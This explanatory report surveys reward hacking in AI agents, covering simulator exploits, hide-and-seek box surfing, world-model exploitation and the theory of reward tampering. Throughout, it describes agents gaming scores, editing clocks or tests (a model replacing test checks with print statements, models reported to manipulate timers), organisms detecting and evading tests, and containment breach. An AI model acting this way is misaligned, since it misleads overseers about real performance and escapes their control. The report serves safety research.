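# Goals defined over environment rules that the agent itself can modify

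## What a goal depends on, and what happens when the agent can change it

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually define a system's goal in terms of its environment. A simulated robot has to cover distance under a simulator's physics, a chess program has to win under the rules of chess, and a coding assistant has to write code that passes a set of tests. Each goal depends on something outside the system working as the designers expect: the physics code, the record of the board or the test files. A system can meet the goal as written without doing what anyone wanted if it finds an error in the environment, edits the environment or escapes from it. Researchers have reported such cases since the 1990s, first in simulated creatures and more recently in language models that run commands on real computers.

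### Agents, environments and rules

In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues define an agent as something that performs actions, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. An agent's environment is everything it acts on, which may be a simulator, a game, a computer system or the physical world. The state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In chess it consists of the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has already moved.

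Environment rules, such as physics code, game rules, file permissions and a clock, fix how the environment responds to an action. Mathematically, they form a transition rule, T(next state | state, action), which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. A legal chess move leads to one position with probability 1, while a die roll spreads the probability over six outcomes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state that this notation assumes T is the same at every step. They defend the assumption by analogy with the laws of physics, which people usually take to be uniform over time.

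The goal is specified by a reward function, a program that turns what happened into a number, often written R(state, action). In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely, so training pushes the agent towards the largest total reward. The states, the actions, the transition function T and the reward function R together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. *Agent Lightning* (2025) applies this model to language models by treating all the text a model produces in one call as a single action.

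Outside training, the reward function's place is often taken by a scorer, a program or model that decides whether a task counts as solved. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, an agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The agent has a folder of files and a command line, and it writes output files that a separate program scores.

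The intended rules are the ones designers have in mind, and the implemented rules are the ones the software enforces. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two differ. Designers expect an agent to approach a task roughly as a person would, so they leave many constraints unstated. A human player respects those constraints out of common sense or physical intuition, but only the implemented constraints limit what an agent can do.

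A reward function therefore describes a task only in combination with a set of rules. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's own score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after they are hit. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they came back. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. If targets had vanished for good, the boat would have had to travel far to get a high score, and the same reward function would have described something much closer to a race.

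### The clock

The rules of CoastRunners at least stayed put. Suppose instead that a company asks an agent to make a program run faster. The program takes 10 seconds. The scorer reads a clock function c when the program starts and again when it ends, and subtracts:

score = c(end) − c(start), where lower is better.

Optimizing the program brings the running time down to 6 seconds. But the clock function is also software on the same computer. If the agent changes it to always return the same number, subtracting one clock reading from the other gives 0, however long the program runs.

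| What the agent does | Written score | Intended result: real running time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Improves the program | 6 | 6 seconds |
| Changes the clock | 0 | 10 seconds |

The two columns agree as long as the clock advances by one second per second, but the written goal doesn't include that condition. The designers treated the clock as an invariant, meaning something a goal refers to that stays the same whatever the agent does. On this computer, however, the agent could alter the clock. Even the fastest real program takes more than 0 seconds, so the written score ranks the changed clock above every honest solution.

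*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this kind of gap. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which captures what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The clock fails this test because switching from the improved program to the changed clock improves the written score from 6 to 0 but raises the real running time from 6 seconds back to 10.

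Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies (ways of choosing actions, including random ones), two genuinely different reward functions can form an unhackable pair only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The theorem covers every policy, but designers can rule some out, for instance by denying the agent permission to write to the clock.

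### Exploiting, editing and leaving

An agent can separate a goal from its intended meaning in three ways, and they call for different responses.

One option for the agent is to exploit implemented rules that differ from the intended ones. Suppose the clock function counts only the time that one processor spends on the program. An agent that shifts most of the work to a second processor brings the score down to 1 while the user still waits 10 seconds. Nobody has altered the clock. It works as programmed, but the designers were wrong about what it measures.

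Another is to edit the rules or the scorer, as in changing the clock. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies the problem with an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a coding model write access to the environment that evaluated its work. The model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements, so the test passed whether or not the code was correct.

Finally, the agent can leave the environment for which the designers wrote the goal. Suppose the agent works in a sandbox, gets into another machine and copies a finished answer from it. The clock is accurate, the scorer is intact, and the program now returns its answer in half a second. Whatever the agent did to the other machine doesn't affect the score, because the goal covers only one program on one computer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists this danger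 as "containment breach", in which an agent may have an incentive to disable or get round the measures that limit where it can operate.

Most simulator exploits count as exploiting the rules, not modifying them. In a 2020 post on specification gaming, DeepMind describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot moved in a way that the physics code allowed and the designers had not foreseen, but it did not rewrite any of that code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that, from the agent's perspective, a software error that yields reward is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

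DeepMind argues that cases of agents exploiting simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, because the fault lies in the designers' false assumption, and designers can make false assumptions just as easily outside simulators. In its example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes or, more likely, never consider whether it does.

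Some cases are hard to classify. Dharna and colleagues report one from StarCraft II, a war game in which researchers were training agents to command small armies. The agents learned to move their units out of the area where the training software had control. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently, which raised the reward. Although the units literally left the field, the handover was part of the implemented rules, so the agents were exploiting the rules. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how the software handled the boundary. If they had penalised the handover instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the case as a flawed reward. Dharna and colleagues concede that the line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy.

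Super Mario World is harder to classify. An error in the game lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that uses this error to write itself a higher score is so far hypothetical in the literature on tampering. Such an agent would exploit one rule to edit another. Whether it counts as editing the rules depends on the state of the scoring afterwards. If points still accrue as they did before, the agent has only exploited the rules, but if it has overwritten the score, it has edited them.

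### Gaming and tampering

Existing terms cover part of this topic. Leike and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any way of getting more reward than intended through loopholes in the process that determines it. In one kind, reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. In the other, reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might tamper with the human feedback that trains the reward function, the observations that go into it, the code that implements it or the computer memory that holds the result.

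Exploiting a simulator counts as gaming under this division, and so does the boat's behavior in the lagoon. Editing the scorer, its inputs or the rules it relies on is tampering. An agent can break out of its sandbox without doing either, since escaping need not change its score.

Everitt and colleagues further divide tampering by whether the agent corrupts the reward function itself or the information that reaches it. Changing the clock corrupts the information, because the scorer still correctly subtracts one reading from the other, but both readings are worthless. Making the scorer print 0 would corrupt the function.

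Usage varies. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting badly specified objectives, and "wireheading" or "reward tampering" for directly manipulating the reward channel. This report uses "reward hacking" more broadly, to mean getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and treats tampering as one kind of it.

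Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A more accurate reward function could in principle fix gaming, though Leike and colleagues say that whether this works in practice is one of the biggest open questions. To counter tampering, they suggest strengthening the software and hardware that carry the reward. A clock that counts one processor's time needs to be replaced with one that counts elapsed time, but the replacement doesn't help if the agent can overwrite it too. Locking the old clock would prevent overwriting but leave the measurement wrong.

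In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and left open whether tampering would matter in practice. It has since appeared in ordinary evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, cites reports from the evaluator METR that leading models manipulated the timer.

### Why the textbook model cannot express tampering

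Textbooks conventionally treat the computation of reward as something the agent cannot change at will, because it defines the task. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure-feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. The paper distinguishes this from the accurate-feedback assumption, which is that the reward the designers supply reflects what they want. Gaming occurs when the accuracy assumption fails, and tampering occurs when the security assumption fails.

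An MDP has a single reward function R, and Kumar and colleagues point out that people use it to evaluate the agent while the agent also learns from it. The clock example shows the problem with using one function for both purposes. If R is the reading of the clock function, changing the clock is the best action available, and nothing in the model distinguishes it from good performance. If R is the real running time, changing the clock earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to do it. Tampering depends on a gap between the signal and the task, so neither version of the model can represent it.

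Describing the environment in more detail doesn't help either. If the environment is the whole computer, with the clock function as part of its state, then the transition rule T never changes. The operating system always permitted writes to that file, so a write is just another action that leads to another state. Calling it tampering requires knowing that people use this part of the state as a measuring instrument and counted on the agent to leave it alone. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify tampering with a reward function from a standard MDP. Their definition therefore adds conditions that the user assumes will hold, under which the implemented reward function will match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. Their example is a small grid world of rocks and diamonds, where an agent can step on the tiles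 that set its own reward.

Kumar and colleagues extend the model instead, in what they call a corrupt-feedback MDP. It keeps a true reward function, which serves only for evaluation. The agent learns from a separate feedback signal D, and D passes through a corruption function c on its way:

observed feedback = c(next state, query, D),

where the query is whatever the agent asked of the feedback provider. Secure feedback is the special case in which c passes D on unchanged. In the clock example D is 10, and in any state where the agent has changed the clock, c turns it into 0. The same structure underlies their REALab platform, a simulated world where movable blocks store the reward. They admit to having no principled way of telling an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback mechanism in working order. What they can measure is how much corruption occurs.

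The secure-feedback assumption is reasonable for many systems. A game simulator's reward channel sits outside the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically apart from the computers that calculate its reward. But as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes, some physical device has to compute even an abstract score, so there are always sequences of actions that would replace the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose agents, since the computer that stores the reward is part of the world they act in.

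A language model with a command line can be close to that position from the start. Agents in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* may come across the parser that reads their answers, or a script that runs the benchmark, during ordinary exploration. Whether their feedback is secure then depends on file permissions and similar settings, which are also environment rules.

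## Agents that exploited errors in simulated physics

Many of the early cases come from physics simulators. A simulator computes motion with approximations that work for the movements its programmers expected, but a search for high scores also tries others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results from researchers who breed programs, robots and virtual creatures. In digital evolution, software copies a population of candidates, makes random changes to the copies and lets the highest scorers produce the next generation. A fitness function computes the score, so it serves as the reward function. The population can improve even if no individual creature learns anything.

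### Free energy

Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over. Falling is physically realistic, so the flaw was in the score. When Sims tried to breed swimmers, the creatures exploited an error in the simulated physics.

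A simulator cuts time into short steps. Sims's first version used Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant for the whole of each step:

new position = position + h × velocity

new velocity = velocity + h × acceleration,

where h is the length of the step. If the force changes during the step, the calculation misses the change. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how the error grows. In reality its energy stays the same, but under Euler's method every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², where ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. Take a step of 0.01 seconds. A slow weight with ω = 1 gains about 1 percent in a simulated second, which few people would notice. A fast one with ω = 20 ends the second with about 50 times the energy it started with.

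The method Sims used to simulate his creatures worked well for ordinary movement, but errors accumulated when something moved fast. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The search favoured good swimmers regardless of where their energy came from, so twitching was more successful than paddling. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) warned that any simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", a line Langdon quotes in a bibliography of the field.

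In later work by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The population evolved toward robots of only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program registered a collision. The physics code then pushed them back out, which added energy, and the robot vibrated its way across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and adjusted the time-step formula. The time step is an environment rule, and these robots changed its value, but only through a formula that the programmers had written, so they were still exploiting the implemented rules.

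In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring them higher the less mechanical stress they put on the plane, cable and pilot. The computer stored the braking force in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for that space rolled over to zero. Programs that braked with enormous force therefore received perfect scores, as if they had applied no force at all.

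### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning agents were just as good at finding such errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

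Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40 percent of the game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The reward function had no terms for boxes or ramps.

The designers had imagined a playground with edges, but the earliest builds had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a piece of wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders did this only in rare cases, and with a box. In both accounts, the reward function correctly measured whether the hiders were hidden.

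Baker and colleagues made two repairs. They added walls, which changed the environment rules by limiting where agents could go, and a penalty, which changed the reward. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10, ten times the size of the reward a hidden team earns in a step. In runs without walls and with a single agent on each side, hiders again ran away behind boxes, and strategies developed through only two stages, compared with six when the walls were in place.

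| Strategy | Training before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run and seekers chase | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million games |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | After box riding |

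After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers began what Baker and colleagues called box surfing. The researchers had expected no further strategies, because locking the ramps seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. In the simulator, the move action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground, and the grab action fixed the agent to a nearby object, including a box under its feet. A seeker that stood on a box, grabbed it and moved therefore took the box along. A person standing on a real box can't slide it across a room by pulling at it, because they need something outside the box to push against.

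The hiders had locked the ramps, but the seekers could still climb them. The seekers dragged a box up to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode the box to the shelter, where they could jump in. This "box surfing" relied on a faulty movement rule that had been in the code from the first game. The rule became worth exploiting only after the hiders had built shelters and put the ramps out of the way, so hundreds of millions of games without box surfing were no evidence that the rule was sound.

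The researchers left this error in place, and the hiders learned to defend themselves by locking all the boxes in advance. This worked only partly, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked everything. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of the six stages of progress, but they also list it among the agents' exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment".

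The hiders also learned to remove ramps permanently. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the contact code, which is supposed to keep solid objects apart, let it through the wall. Seekers could not use a ramp outside the playground, so the hiders did not have to lock it. In a simpler version of the environment, Baker and colleagues gave both teams a negative reward for taking an object outside. This removed the incentive to exploit the contact code without changing the code itself. The hiders in that version pulled the ramp into their room and shut themselves in with it.

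In another variant, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. The rule that froze the seekers kept them from acting but didn't stop other agents from moving them. The hiders used this strategy despite a −1 penalty for going too close to the outer walls, which was meant to keep them near the food.

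The penalty delayed the trap but did not prevent it. The trap appeared after about 35 billion samples of experience without the penalty, about 70 billion when the penalty applied after the preparation phase, and about 140 billion when it applied throughout. In the last case, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

### Outside the physics code

In StarCraft II, agents left the battlefield, which led the game's built-in AI to fight for them. They exploited the connection between the game and the training software. Better physics code would not have helped, because the agents gained by going where their own decisions no longer counted. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing.

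Another of their cases used a real circuit board instead of a simulator. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell used digital evolution to connect transistors on the board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25 kilohertz. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing of such a circuit, to force an unusual design. The score rewarded any output signal, then closeness to the target frequency, then steadiness. They sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

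One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a high score.

The radio circuit exploited real electromagnetism, which has no bug for the designers to correct. They could only shield the board or sample for longer. Their mistake was to assume that the circuit's environment ended at the edge of the board. Solutions like this also tend to be fragile, and the radio would presumably have lost its signal if someone had switched off the computers nearby. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two frequencies apart. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it got worse when he disabled parts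 that were not connected to the main circuit.

None of these agents rewrote the rules. The movement code in hide-and-seek was the same after a game of box surfing as before it. Human players did find a way to rewrite the rules of Super Mario World, using an error that lets a player's moves run arbitrary code. In normal play, the game's program fixes what each button press does. Once the error has taken effect, the player's inputs become a program that can replace the rules for the rest of the session. The console's hardware works as before, but a goal such as "finish the game under its own rules" no longer has a definite meaning, because the player can choose the rules.

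A more modest case from digital evolution involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with target outputs stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the test, the missing files gave that candidate and all the others perfect scores. The deletion thus changed the test for the whole population, unlike the twitching of a simulated swimmer that exploits physics errors, which benefits only the swimmer and its offspring.

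### Whether patching is enough

A common reply is that researchers fix such bugs once they see them, and the record partly supports this. After Sims patched his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The GenProg researchers eventually closed every loophole they found. Hand-written physics code is also fairly easy to repair because a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, which isn't possible when the simulator is a neural network.

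But one patch was often not enough. The StarCraft agents first exploited the reward for damaging enemies. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate, so the agents let these enemies recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off. After the researchers patched that, the agents started leaving the battlefield. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

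Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs, which never changed, and to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed the test. On his third attempt, Ofria succeeded by tracking replication in the environment where the organisms lived and removing any that replicated faster than their ancestors.

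The reply also assumes that somebody notices the bug. Feldt grew suspicious because near-perfect landings appeared almost at once, but the StarCraft scores looked like ordinary progress. A bug in the Atari game Q*bert stayed hidden through decades of play until an agent trained at the University of Freiburg found it, raising the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

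A stronger search can also find errors that a weaker one missed, so an environment that has survived years of testing with weaker agents may still fail with a better one. Dharna and colleagues report a case from NetHack, a dungeon game, where the task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. One agent succeeded 40 percent of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made the monsters change appearance at random until one beside it looked like the Oracle. The scorer checked only appearance, so this counted as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more deeply, with the help of a reward signal from a language model.

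Researchers volunteered or published the stories in both collections because they were surprising, so the collections can't be used to estimate how often exploits happen. They also can't include exploits that nobody noticed, which makes discovery look more reliable than it is.

Outside a simulator, waiting for a problem to appear before fixing it can damage real equipment. In one experiment, an agent learned to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor and held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared the reactor might break. The team then removed the agent's control of those coils and retrained it successfully.

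Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining after each new exploit cannot reliably prevent the next one. The cases support this conclusion for complicated environments and increasingly capable agents, but with a small simulator and a fixed training method, several rounds of patching have often been enough to complete the experiment.

### The same search also finds useful things

Neither collection treats these surprises purely as failures. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers can find a simulator's bugs by running a search that exploits them. Feldt's overflow error led him to work on evolution as a tool for testing software, which later authors recognised as an early contribution to the field of search-based software engineering.

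The strongest example in the newer collection is a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote in 2014. It assembled virtual quantum optics experiments from standard laboratory parts and searched for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible shared states. He thought the program could reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement (3 × 3), but a week later it had found an arrangement with ten.

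Krenn's simulator was right and his limit was wrong, even though the score, like the one that had exposed the flaw in the carbon model, was higher than experts thought possible. After several days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, he realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about and that nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement. Further work revealed a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and several groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

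Researchers could not tell Krenn's discovery from Punch's collapsed carbon by score alone, so they had to check each result by other means. When Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program that seemed too short to do its job, his team expected to find a bug. They ran the program on every possible case and found it was correct. Dharna and colleagues argue that science can make good use of these searches because it has such checks, including experiments, proofs and independent replication. They also doubt people will be able to inspect by hand all the exploits that more capable systems may find.

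## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

Some simulators use a world model instead of hand-written physics code. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of an environment to predict what happens after each action. Developers can use it in place of the environment. The agent picks an action, the network predicts the next state, and the agent responds to that prediction. This is useful when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they often are with robots. However, the implemented rules are then whatever the network predicts, including its mistakes.

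### A learned version of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from the shooting game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters at the far side of a room shoot fireballs, which the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

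Their system has three parts. An image compressor turns each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A predictor takes the compressed frame and the agent's action, and produces a probability distribution over the next compressed frame, along with the probability that the player dies. It also carries a hidden state from step to step, a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far. The third part, the controller, chooses the action:

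action = W × [compressed frame, hidden state],

where W is a table of adjustable weights. The controller has only 1,088 weights, while the predictor has about 1.7 million and the compressor about 4.4 million.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the compressor and then the predictor on the recordings. They then evolved controllers, keeping those that survived longest inside the predictor. This stage required no images, because the controller received the predictor's output directly and sent its actions directly back.

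### Fireballs that never formed

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement can do in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller can exploit the predictor's errors. The first is that the predictor only approximates Doom (it could not keep the number of monsters right) and is least reliable in situations unlike the recordings it was trained on. Selecting policies for long survival therefore favours those that reach such situations, if the errors there help the agent survive. The second is that the controller receives the predictor's hidden state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

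In Doom itself, a fireball's position and the rule for how fireballs move are separate pieces of software, and the player's movement keys can't delete either. In the predictor, a fireball exists only as a pattern in the compressed frame and the hidden state. The hidden state also affects how the network responds to the next action, and every action changes the hidden state. A controller that can read the hidden state can learn which moves steer the predictor towards predictions without fireballs, so its moves influence the simulator's effective physics. The controller never alters the predictor's weights, so it is still exploiting the implemented rules rather than editing them, but the distinction is less clear than with a bug in a physics engine.

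### One goal under two sets of rules

The predictor gives probabilities, so the software has to draw one outcome at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the usual formula, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the predictor gives a 10 percent chance that a monster shoots, that chance stays at 10 percent at temperature 1, rises to about 16 percent at 1.30, and falls to about one in 3.5 billion at 0.10. A higher temperature also makes the details of each outcome vary more.

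Ha and Schmidhuber trained five controllers, each at a different temperature, and tested them in the real game. The scores are average survival times in steps, with the spread across games.

| Temperature in training | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
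| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

Both columns use the same reward function, one point for each step survived, and differ only in the transition rule. The controller trained at temperature 0.10 survives almost the full minute inside its world model but less than six seconds in Doom, slightly worse than random play. The controller trained at temperature 1.15 survives less than half as long inside its world model, but more than five times as long in the game. Choosing a controller by its training score would therefore have selected the one that does worst in Doom.

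Not all of the low-temperature failures came from the agent exploiting the simulator. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did, because the predictor never produced the less likely outcome in which a fireball forms. Nearly every policy then earned a near-perfect score, so dodging gave a policy no advantage in the search. Making fireballs vanish is a different failure because it requires a predictor that produces some, but the table doesn't separate the two. The table also doesn't test the explanation about the hidden state, because it varies the temperature and not what the controller can see.

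Added randomness helps with both failures. It brings the fireballs back, and it makes the predictor respond less consistently to the same moves. A trick that relies on one exact response will then often fail, while dodging works across many versions of the same scene. At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than Doom because fireballs moved erratically and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The controller therefore did better in the real game than in training.

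Too much randomness made the world model so hard that the controller learned less. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller only just passed the threshold of 750, although it took fewer risks and its results varied less. Adding randomness also doesn't correct the predictor's errors. The best temperature is hard to find using the world model alone, because scores there fall steadily as the temperature rises. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best of the five temperatures tested.

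### How accurate a world model has to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compared two reward functions under one set of rules. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition rules, the real T and the learned T′. Write J for the expected total reward of a policy. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

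J(A) > J(B) under T, but J(B) > J(A) under T′.

If the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, every learned rule is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real one does, or all policies score the same under one of the two rules. The problem remains even when only nearly optimal policies are considered. With a finite list of policies, designers can find an imperfect but unhackable reward function except in some degenerate cases. The paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee an unexploitable world model.

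This theorem says that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. A second result limits the loss. Let δ be the largest gap between the real and the learned probabilities for any state and action, and let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. The two rules can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than one step's full reward in each direction as long as the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count in its total, is at most

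1 + 1/√δ.

With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A predictor 100 times as accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps. A horizon of 2,100 steps, the length of a full game in the Doom experiment, would require a δ of less than one in four million. The bound is conservative because a single badly predicted situation can determine δ. The proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. Still, the bound explains why researchers usually keep imagined episodes short.

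### Later cases in games and robotics

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to play a battle arena game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only inside a world model, in deliberately long episodes of 1,400 steps. Kieto then tested it in real games against the game's built-in opponent. The first version won none. With longer episodes and a revised reward, the policy won 33.7 percent of real games on one side of the map, the radiant side.

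Further training then made the policy collapse. In two runs, real wins repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the collapse that Kieto analysed, no quantity measured inside the world model, including reward and deaths, had a correlation with real wins stronger than 0.37. Kills and deaths in the real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the world model gave too much reward for safe play and the reward penalised deaths.

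Kieto's result bears on Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation because the policy never saw the predictor's memory. It saw only the observations that a player of the real game would get, rebuilt from the predicted state. Hiding the internal state may make exploitation harder, but it doesn't prevent it.

In robotics, the world model is often a video generator that shows what a robot arm's camera would see. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe "hallucinated success", in which the video shows a successful grasp but the real gripper misses, so training rewards the miss. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often such errors occur. They altered successful action sequences, ran them to see which failed, and had world models predict the outcomes. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model scored about 80 percent of the failures as successes.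 On a real arm, a model they had fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations made success-like predictions for 90 percent of failures. A network trained on only one action in each situation can fit its data without learning what a different action would have done.

Language models can also serve as world models, and they may invent rewards as well as events. In a text game from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the agent tried dancing in a closet. The simulated game returned "You can't dance here" but still awarded ten points, and the agent then treated dancing as worthwhile. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't estimate how common it is.

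### Penalising uncertain predictions

One remedy is to train several predictors and compare them. Where the recordings were plentiful they should agree, and where they disagree, at least some of them are guessing. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied this to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with five predictors and a modified reward:

new reward = reward − λ × disagreement,

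where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards inside the world model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. At 2.0 or above it stood still or barely moved. A value of 1.0 worked. The team also trained a walking policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot, with no physics simulator, and ran it on the hardware. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the trade-off: a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and actual reward but lowered the imagined reward.

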